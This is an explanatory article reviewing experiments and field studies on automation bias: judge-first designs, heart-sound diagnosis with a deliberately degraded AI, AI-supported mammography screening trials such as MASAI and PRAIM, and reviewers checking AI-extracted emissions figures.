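Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that people rarely analyse each AI recommendation and its explanation, and instead form a general rule about whether to follow the AI. An explanation may then only make the AI look more competent. In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some screens showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. Three other designs, intended to force people to think, made them answer first and then let them revise, made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or showed it only if they clicked a button.

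When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people under forcing. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people under forcing and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong.

Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy (57% correct against 56%). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right.

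Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to handle the AI's errors best on the screens they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, but they were also the group that clearly preferred the ordinary screens. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a 30-second wait.

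Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the order of judgment on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. On the findings where experts disagree least, those who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%), but both differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance.

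The radiologists who judged first hardly used the AI. After seeing its output, they changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with it.

### An AI that fails in stages

Schlicker and colleagues recruited 48 participants: 18 medical students in their final year, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds through headphones, with two visual displays of the sound on screen, and classified each one as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Everyone could replay the recordings as often as they liked.

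The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. But they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was 90% accurate in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that the system had broken down.

Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In every block, the combination of person and AI was less accurate than one of the two alone. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. From the second block on, they did better than the AI but worse than people in the judge-first group had done before seeing its recommendations. That group's unassisted accuracy did not change significantly over the four blocks.

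In the last block, the group that judged first scored 52% and the other group 65%. These scores are also the share of AI errors each group caught, because the AI was wrong about every recording and there were only two possible answers. Random guessing would have scored 50%. The group that judged first had done better than 52% on their first listen, but then switched from some of their correct answers to the AI's wrong ones.

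The pattern over the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the gap in the last block could be due to chance. Given how much the participants varied, the true difference in that block could plausibly be anything from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but much stronger evidence against a large benefit when one was most needed.

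### Why physicians gave up correct answers

Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) said afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting worse. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, 37.5% said so. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although by the end it was wrong every time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, mentions some in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make errors. But clinicians have to recognize the errors for this to happen, and the heart-sound trials never revealed the right answer. Participants could discover the AI's mistakes only by disagreeing with it and concluding that they were right.

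To see how hard that is, suppose a physician working alone is right 75% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. The table gives the expected number of disagreements in each block of ten recordings and how often the AI would be right in those cases.

| Block | AI's accuracy | Disagreements in ten recordings | AI right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 4.5 | 33% |
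| 3 | 50% | 5 | 25% |
| 4 | 0% | 7.5 | 0% |

The physician would see one or two more disagreements in the second block than in the first, which could easily be due to chance or a few difficult recordings. Yet deferring to the AI has changed from the right policy to the wrong one. A physician who still believed the stated 96% would expect the AI to be right in 89% of their disagreements, and would have good reason to defer even after writing down an answer first.

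Schlicker and colleagues offer a similar explanation. In the group that judged first, confidence in unassisted answers had dropped significantly by the third block, although those answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. The researchers suggest that the reported accuracy led physicians to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI.

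They call these findings exploratory, and the evidence for them is thin. They did not vary the stated accuracy, so the experiment can't show that the 96% figure caused the deference. The comparison of speeds also depends on when each decline became statistically detectable. Participants rated their confidence for every recording but their trust only twice per block, so an early fall in trust would have been harder to detect.

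Knowing how patients fared might not have been enough either. In one experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Viñas and colleagues, 2026), an AI labelled fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The drug had no effect, as 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. According to DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), they did not realise that the drug was useless. A physician who treats most of the "sensitive" patients will see many of them recover, and can take this as proof that the label was right. To find the error, the physician must compare them with untreated patients, but following the AI leaves few untreated patients in the "sensitive" group.

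### How much the heart-sound result can bear

More than a third of the participants were students, who may defer to an AI more than practising physicians do. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an experiment on ear infections, used an index of how far the AI misled people, with values above 1 meaning that it pulled them towards wrong diagnoses. The index was 1.4 for medical students and 0.9 for clinicians with at least 11 years' experience. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, but with only 11 experienced physicians they could have missed a sizeable one.

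All participants also completed the blocks in the same order, so the AI got worse as they grew more tired. Tiredness does not seem to have impaired their hearing, since unassisted accuracy held up, but it may have made them less willing to disagree with the AI. The mismatched displays may also have contributed to the difference between the groups, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the AI's fall to 0%. The mismatch alone can't explain the poor final answers of people who judged first, because they saw it on their first listen and their first answers were still about as accurate as before.

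Few real systems would go from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice, because each week would look much like the last. But a physician in a clinic has more grounds for overruling the AI than the participants had, because the physician can examine the patient, read the vital signs and order another test.

### Where judging first helped

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports the result that the theory predicts. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations matched the answer of an expert panel, and half contained a deliberate error in professional language. When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first chose the right plan and reason 53.5%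 of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. Trainees who judged first copied the misleading advice completely in 26% of cases, compared with 47% for the other group. When the advice was good, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

Yan's trainees could settle a disagreement with the AI more easily than the physicians could. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the work. The misleading advice was that the pupil was not engaged, and a trainee who had already noticed the notes could see that the advice did not account for them. The physicians had no written description to check, only a heart sound, and their AI gave a one-word verdict. Yan told the trainees that the advice came from an AI but apparently gave no accuracy figure, so they had less reason to assume that it was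 more accurate than they were. Their AI was also wrong half the time from the start, so they did not have to notice a decline in its accuracy.

The result is limited because Yan selected the scenarios, did not preregister the analysis, and gave the two groups slightly different steps after the advice. Trainees who saw the advice first also got a prompt to reread the scenario, which should have helped them if it had any effect.

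The order made less difference when the AI was strong. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who judged first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly higher than 82%, but they did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone averaged 87%, so anchoring on its answers usually helped.

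The net benefit of judging first therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. The next table compares how much judging first helps when the AI is wrong with how much it hurts when the AI is right. The last column gives the AI error rate above which it helps more than it hurts overall, if both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

| Experiment | Gain when AI is wrong | Cost when AI is right | Break-even error rate |
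|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues (all three forcing designs) | 19 points | about 5 points | 21% |
| Fogliato and colleagues (least disputed findings) | 4 points | 2 points | 33% |
| Yan | 16 points | 1 point | 6% |

These thresholds are rough. In Yan's statistical model, which adjusts for differences in the trainees' starting ability, the loss is nearer 4 or 5 points and the threshold is about 22%. If a missed error is much worse than a wrong refusal, all the thresholds fall. But an AI that is wrong in one case in a hundred would be below every threshold in the table. With such an AI, judging first would usually lower accuracy slightly while protecting against rare failures.

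Forcing people to think after they have seen the advice has also had mixed results. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a warning beside a chatbot's manipulative recommendations reduced the share that people followed from 72% to 54%. A version that also required a written response had no detectable benefit, though each group had only 30 people. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest. These reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations did better.

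### Using the first judgement

Judging first leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. Without that record, nobody can tell which answers the AI changed. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends that clinics store the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then look at changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

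A hospital can also use the record to detect a decline that no individual physician would notice. For the physician in the earlier calculation, who is 75% accurate, a fall in the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60% adds only one or two disagreements in ten recordings. If the hospital pools 240 first judgements from different patients, disagreements should rise from about 72 to 108, far more than chance would explain. The hospital would still have to find out whether the AI, the physicians or the patients had changed. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions than a physician treating patients under time pressure.

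A hospital could also have a second person settle disagreements with the AI instead of asking the first to revise. *Beyond AI advice* models this arrangement, with the first person and the AI judging independently. If two physicians are each right 75% of the time and mistakes are unrelated, the formula gives accuracies of 90%, 79%, 75% and 56% for the four levels of AI accuracy in the heart-sound experiment. In the first three blocks, this is at least as good as the better of the physician and the AI. In the last, where the AI is always wrong, it is much worse than the physician alone, because the final answer is right only if both physicians are right. The second physician would also have to listen to 30% of the recordings even while the AI was working well.

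For any such comparison, the AI's answer must also be independent of the physician's. In Everett's judge-first group, physicians pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and the model had instructions to analyse the case before considering them. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of 29 sampled cases, compared with 3% in a matched sample where the AI had not received any physician's answers. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for a second opinion. The software should therefore withhold the physician's answer until the AI has given its own.

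## Breast cancer screening: how AI and radiologists divide the reading

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If either sees something suspicious, radiologists usually decide at a consensus meeting whether to recall her for further tests. Because each image normally has two readers, a programme can give part of the reading to an AI and still have a radiologist look at every image. A Swedish trial and a German study divided the work in different ways, and both found more cancers with AI than without it, although an earlier laboratory experiment had given reason to expect problems.

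Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for about every 2,300 extra readings. Radiologists find cancer in only five or six of every 1,000 women screened, and people tend to miss what they rarely see. In retrospective studies, 20–30% of interval cancers, which appear after a normal result and before the next screening, had already looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram.

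In Germany the two radiologists read independently, but in the Swedish region of Skåne the second can see the first's decision and can anchor on it, just as a radiologist can anchor on an AI's answer.

### A warning from the laboratory

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers attributed to an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

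| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

The last column gives the catch rate. Even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, corrected fewer than half of the errors. When the suggestion was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than the others did.

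These figures don't show how much of the failure the AI caused. Every radiologist saw suggestions throughout, so nobody knows how well they would have rated the same 12 mammograms alone. The scale also has several categories, so a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still choose another wrong category. The suggestions were simulated, and 30% of the last 40 were wrong, far more than a hospital should expect from a real system. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs confirming.

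RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that Dratsch suggested showing radiologists the AI's confidence, teaching them how it reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The field studies instead changed who read which images and when the AI's findings appeared.

### MASAI: one reader for most women, two for the riskiest

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used AI to decide how many radiologists read each examination. A commercial program, Transpara, scored the risk of cancer from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to read the images before switching on the marks. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were told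 to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

A computer assigned 105,934 women at random to this procedure or to ordinary double reading. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the results for the whole trial, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up.

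| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The extra cancers are unlikely to be due to chance, since the true increase could plausibly be from 9% to 51%.

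The saving was possible because sorting the exams by score concentrated the cancers in a small share of them. Lång and colleagues give the breakdown for the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, one radiologist needs 100 hours to find a cancer among the examinations with the lowest AI scores, while two radiologists together need about half an hour among those with the highest. In the net-benefit formula, p is so small for the low-scoring examinations that a second reading can add very little, however good the reader is.

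Radiologists rejected most of the AI's warnings. They recalled 416 of the 2,875 women with a score of 10, and half of those recalled had cancer. Even in the riskiest 1%, where their instructions favoured recall, they recalled only 39% over the whole trial. Most of the warnings were false alarms, so without these refusals the programme would have recalled far more healthy women. Some refusals may have been mistakes, but the recall figures alone aren't enough to tell how many.

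### What the interval cancers add

A reader who misses a cancer may not find out for a year or more, so interval cancers are the main test of whether single reading did harm. The trial was designed to show that the AI procedure would not increase them by more than 20% compared with double reading. There were 12% fewer with the AI procedure, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The procedure therefore passed the test, though the top of that range was close to the 20% limit.

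Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the trial did not establish this, because a difference of 11 cancers between groups of 53,000 could easily be chance. The make-up of the interval cancers was encouraging, with 38 larger than two centimetres in the AI group and 48 in the other group, but the same caution applies.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the double-reading group, a statistically significant difference. This needs careful interpretation because the calculation counts only diagnosed cancers. Screening and interval cancers together came to 420 in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so the 65 extra ones probably have undiagnosed counterparts in the double-reading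 group. Some of these will appear at a later screening, when treatment may be harder. Others might never cause harm, and finding such cancers is overdiagnosis.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper from July 2026, argues that the additional cancers point to a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial also found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are confined to the milk ducts and often stay there. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the grade that usually grows most slowly. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. The next screening round should help show whether the benefit is real, because if the AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, that round should find fewer advanced ones.

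### PRAIM: an alert after the radiologist's answer

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of an AI that prompts radiologists to reconsider their readings. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and for 260,739 women at least one of them used AI software from the company Vara. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Vara.

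The software tags a little over half of all examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also selects the most suspicious 1.5%, but shows no warning when the radiologist opens them. If the radiologist calls one of these examinations normal, the software shows an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist can change the answer or keep it. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net.

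In the AI group, 3,959 examinations were suspicious enough for an alert. Radiologists saw the alert on 2,233 of them and accepted it on 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and the detection of 204 cancers, about one in eight of all the cancers found in the group. The researchers say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be slightly overstated, since a second radiologist also read each examination and could have flagged some of the cancers.

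The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out whether the radiologists missed cancers that the AI had flagged.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% with a plausible range of 6% to 31%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. In situ cancers made up about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, a larger share than in MASAI, so the question of overdiagnosis is more pressing here.

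The adjustment matters because PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tags beforehand. Some used it to read the examinations tagged "normal" and then read the rest with their usual software, partly because the usual software could enlarge all four images at once. This left the control group with more of the women who had cancer.

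Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan when they discovered this. They gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the AI's tag and the radiologists involved. Before the adjustment, the AI group had only 8% more cancers per woman, and its recall rate was higher (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). They also tested the method on a placebo comparison that should have shown no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The adjustment is reasonable and survived many checks, but the size of the benefit depends on it, unlike in MASAI.

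### Who judges first, and what the AI can change

The designs differ in what a radiologist knows before looking at the image and in which mistakes the AI can cause. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a third arrangement, used in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD. The study's radiologists could not see the AI's results while reading. If the AI's score exceeded a threshold, the examination went to the consensus meeting whatever the radiologists thought.

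| Study | What the radiologist sees first | What the AI contributes | Cases that get more attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | The AI's rating | A complete answer | None |
| MASAI | A risk score | Marks on the image, after a first reading | Score 10, from a second radiologist |
| PRAIM | A "normal" tag or nothing | A challenge to the answer "normal" | Alerts, from the same radiologist |
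| ScreenTrustCAD | Nothing from the AI | A separate vote | High scores, from the consensus meeting |

PRAIM's alert resembles cognitive forcing, since the radiologist has to answer before it appears. But the physicians in the heart-sound experiment saw the AI's verdict on every recording, while PRAIM's alert appeared on fewer than 1% of examinations, and only when the radiologist had answered "normal". It therefore could not lead a radiologist to abandon a correct suspicion. It could cause false alarms, but accepted alerts went to a consensus meeting before any recall, and about half of them did not lead to one.

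Unlike the one-word verdicts on heart sounds, the alert marked an area of the image, so the radiologist could inspect it and decide whether it looked like a tumour. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of trainee radiologists, suggests that people don't always make this check. Some trainees changed a rating because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and about as many did so because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

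The designs would also fail differently. Two radiologists would still read every image if PRAIM's alerts stopped working. But if MASAI's scores became unreliable, women with cancer could receive low scores, and only one radiologist instead of two would then read their images, with a score on the screen suggesting that nothing was wrong.

### Which explanations have been tested

In the randomized MASAI trial in Skåne, the combination of scores, marks, instructions and selective double reading found more cancers than ordinary double reading did. The trial tested these parts only together, so it can't show which of them caused the increase.

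Lång and colleagues designed the procedure to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to search harder and miss fewer cancers when they knew an examination was high-risk, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low-risk. This is plausible, but the total number of false alarms hardly changed, and nobody compared radiologists who saw the scores with radiologists who divided the work the same way but did not see them.

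Hernström and colleagues point to two earlier studies, one Swedish and one Hungarian, in which an AI and one radiologist found only 4–5% more cancers than two radiologists. They suggest MASAI did better because its radiologists had the AI's information while reading, though they say the different software may also explain the result. The studies differed in other ways too, so this comparison is weak evidence that showing radiologists the score helps.

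They also suggest that radiologists learned to use the AI over time, because the increase in cancers found was 20% in the interim analysis and 29% in the final one. Subtracting the interim figures from the final ones gives an increase of about 57% among the last 26,000 women. That later group was small, so the difference between 20% and 57% could be due to chance rather than learning.

Eisemann and colleagues argue that showing the alert only after the radiologist has answered, as PRAIM did, limits automation bias. The study did not test showing it earlier. It did record which answers changed, which is better evidence than a comparison of averages. In 204 women with cancer, a radiologist first answered "normal", then saw the alert and accepted it.

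A simulation supports the idea that such alerts can help physicians catch findings they had missed. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed chest X-rays to 231 emergency physicians in Turkey. When physicians had overlooked a small collapsed lung, they switched to ordering a CT scan 62% of the time after seeing the AI's mark. But the AI was right about every X-ray, so the experiment doesn't show how often physicians would have accepted a false alert.

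Eisemann and colleagues also suggest that automation bias from the "normal" tag may be beneficial, because it discourages needless recalls. Their unadjusted figures don't show this. The AI rated every examination, including those in the control group, where radiologists could not see the result, so we can compare how radiologists handled "normal" examinations with and without the tag.

| Examinations the AI rated normal | Tag available to at least one radiologist | Tag hidden |
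|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists with the tag recalled slightly more of these women and found fewer cancers among them. If the tag made them less attentive, we would expect them to miss more cancers, just as Skitka's students made errors of omission when their aid gave no warning. The difference is borderline statistically significant, and the two groups came from different mixes of sites and radiologists. If the effect is real, radiologists missed about 16 cancers because of the tag, far fewer than the 204 found after alerts.

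Dratsch's experiment measured how often radiologists corrected a wrong answer, while the field studies measured how many cancers the whole system found, so the contrast between them does not show that radiologists in clinics are immune to automation bias. A system can find more cancers even if radiologists rarely correct the AI's misses, provided that those misses are few and the AI flags enough of the cancers that radiologists overlook. MASAI's radiologists were also experienced, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could make radiologists rely too much on the AI over time. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University.

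### Low-risk examinations with no radiologist

If a radiologist must read 5,000 low-score examinations to find one cancer, a programme might consider leaving them to AI alone, which would mean full automation for most women. The idea predates both field studies. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, a review, describes a 2020 simulation on past Swedish mammograms in which examinations below a threshold went to a "no radiologist" stream. The results suggested that AI could halve the radiologists' work.

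A rough estimate from MASAI's interim figures is that leaving mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 unread would have saved about two-thirds of the remaining readings in the AI group and missed six of the 244 cancers. Someone would still have to deal with symptoms that women report, such as a lump. Such symptoms accounted for about a quarter of recalls among women with scores below 10.

Eisemann and colleagues made a similar calculation for PRAIM, treating every "normal" tag as the final result. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read. Compared with ordinary double reading, screening in the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers and led to 15% fewer recalls.

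That comparison makes automation seem to have almost no downside because it counts the cancers found through the alerts as a benefit of automation. A programme can use the alerts and still have radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal". If nobody read those examinations, the programme would miss the 20 cancers that radiologists found among them, or one for every 7,700 women with the tag. For each cancer missed, it would avoid about 94 recalls of women without cancer and save about 170 hours of reading, at the average of 39 seconds that PRAIM's radiologists spent on a tagged examination. If the tag had already made the radiologists less attentive, the control group gives a better estimate of the loss, which is one cancer for every 4,300 women. Whether automation is worthwhile depends on what else the radiologists would do with the time and on how much the delay would harm the women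 whose cancers were missed.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study from January 2026, found that an updated model gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. With the updated model, fewer of these cancers would therefore go to one reader or none. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%, so the update did not help with cancers that radiologists had not found at screening.

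A less drastic option is to replace only the second radiologist. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in March 2026, tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. In a simulation, using the AI as the second reader cut reading time by 32% and found 17.7% more cancers. When the researchers then ran the system at 12 working sites, without affecting any woman's care, the new images differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset its threshold. A badly set threshold mostly wastes time or loses a second opinion as long as a radiologist reads every image. But if the threshold determined which women's images no radiologist read, the first sign of a mistake could be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later.

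## Checking figures taken from company reports: the cost of saying the AI is wrong

A reviewer can usually accept an AI's recommendation with one click, but rejecting it often takes more work, such as writing a reason or finding the right answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this extra work in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. About half had to type in the correct value whenever they said a figure was wrong. These people missed more of the AI's errors than the others did, but they also rejected fewer correct figures.

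### Ten tables and three experimental conditions

Each screen showed a table from a company report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". Companies divide their greenhouse gas emissions into direct emissions from their operations (Scope 1), emissions from the electricity they buy (Scope 2) and other indirect emissions along the value chain (Scope 3). The participant had to find the right row and year, compare the number in the table with the AI's, and answer "correct" or "incorrect". Rules at the bottom of the screen explained which values counted. For example, a value had to cover the whole company and be in tonnes.

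The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, without using an AI, and based the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with such tables. Experts had already established the correct values.

The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and varied three things at random, which gave eight groups. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while others could reject a figure without doing so. The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 pay, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The other seven suggestions, four wrong and three correct, were the same for everyone, and only these counted towards the results.

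A week earlier, the researchers had surveyed 3,187 people about their attitudes to AI and automation. Only 1,230 of them came back to check the tables, so more than half of the final participants had not taken the survey.

People caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of mistakes they needed to understand the rules to see.

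### What the required correction changed

Accuracy was 68% among people who had to supply corrections and 66% among those who did not, a small but statistically significant difference. This overall difference combines two opposite changes. An earlier version of the study in *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) includes the full regression table, and its coefficients convert to roughly the following rates.

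| | No correction required | Correction required |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures accepted | 28% | 33% |
| Right figures rejected | 38% | 31% |

The catch rate therefore fell from about 72% to 67%, and the false override rate fell from 38% to 31%. In both cases d′ is about 0.9, so people were about equally good at telling right figures from wrong ones, but they needed to be more suspicious before they said "incorrect". Benk and Miller (2026) argue that studies of accuracy and reliance can overlook how a design changes the amount of evidence people need before they decide.

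The difference in accuracy disappeared in the regression, but the regression adjusted for the time people spent, and people spent longer when they had to supply corrections. The adjustment may therefore remove part of the requirement's effect, so the raw comparison of 68% with 66% is the better guide.

Saving effort is the obvious explanation, but there may be others. To type the right value, a person has to find it in the table, and may then discover that the AI was right. This would explain the drop in needless rejections but not the rise in missed errors. Some people may also have suspected an error but accepted the figure because they couldn't work out the right one.

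Roughly three-quarters of all needless rejections came from one table, in a report by BlackBerry. The AI's figure was right, but seeing this required knowledge of two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and 79% of people rejected it. The test included only three right figures, so the false override rates of 31% and 38% are a poor guide to how often people would reject right figures in other reports.

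Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the missed errors were due to the AI. Participants checked only ten tables each, and typing corrections may become more of a burden over a working day.

### What a reviewer gains by accepting

Suppose, as an illustration, that a company pays a reviewer 10 cents per figure and the AI is wrong about one figure in five. The reviewer needs 20 seconds to compare a figure with the table, then 2 seconds to accept it or 30 seconds to reject it and type a correction.

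| What the reviewer does | Hourly pay if rejecting takes 30 seconds | Hourly pay if rejecting takes 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every figure and rejects the wrong ones | $13 | $16 |
| Checks every figure but accepts them all | $16 | $16 |
| Accepts every figure without looking | $180 | $180 |

A reviewer who notices an error and accepts it anyway saves 28 seconds, enough to check and accept another figure and start on a third. The reviewer can earn about 13 cents in that time, more than the pay for the figure itself. Making rejection as quick as acceptance removes this reward, but not the much larger reward for accepting figures without looking at them. A company would soon notice someone who approved 1,800 figures an hour, but might not notice someone who skipped every third table. Daily quotas can put similar pressure on salaried staff.

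The extra work matters most when the reviewer has little to lose from a missed error. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts and has to repair any error found. If it takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there, R minutes to repair it, and c minutes to deal with it later if nobody finds it, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error exceeds

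κ / (c − R).

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. If the repair took an hour instead of ten minutes, the threshold would rise only to 0.93%. But someone other than the reviewer usually loses those 600 minutes. For a reviewer who personally stands to lose only 20 minutes, the threshold is 50%, and it rises to 100% if the repair takes 15 minutes. A company that loses a lot from each error may therefore see no harm in a longer correction form, even though it gives reviewers a reason to stop checking.

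### Paying for accuracy

A bonus that gave reviewers a stake in being right had no consistent effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. The bonus was small. A participant with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence, less than a penny per table. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may also have thought the top 10% was out of reach, or may already have been doing their best. More effort might not have helped someone who didn't understand the accounting rules.

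A larger bonus worked on problems that were easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had 114 people find the exits of difficult mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. Anyone can check a maze with enough patience, so effort was more likely to help than with the emissions tables. However, each participant did mazes at both rates and may have saved their effort for the better-paid ones, so a company that paid the higher rate for every case might see a smaller effect.

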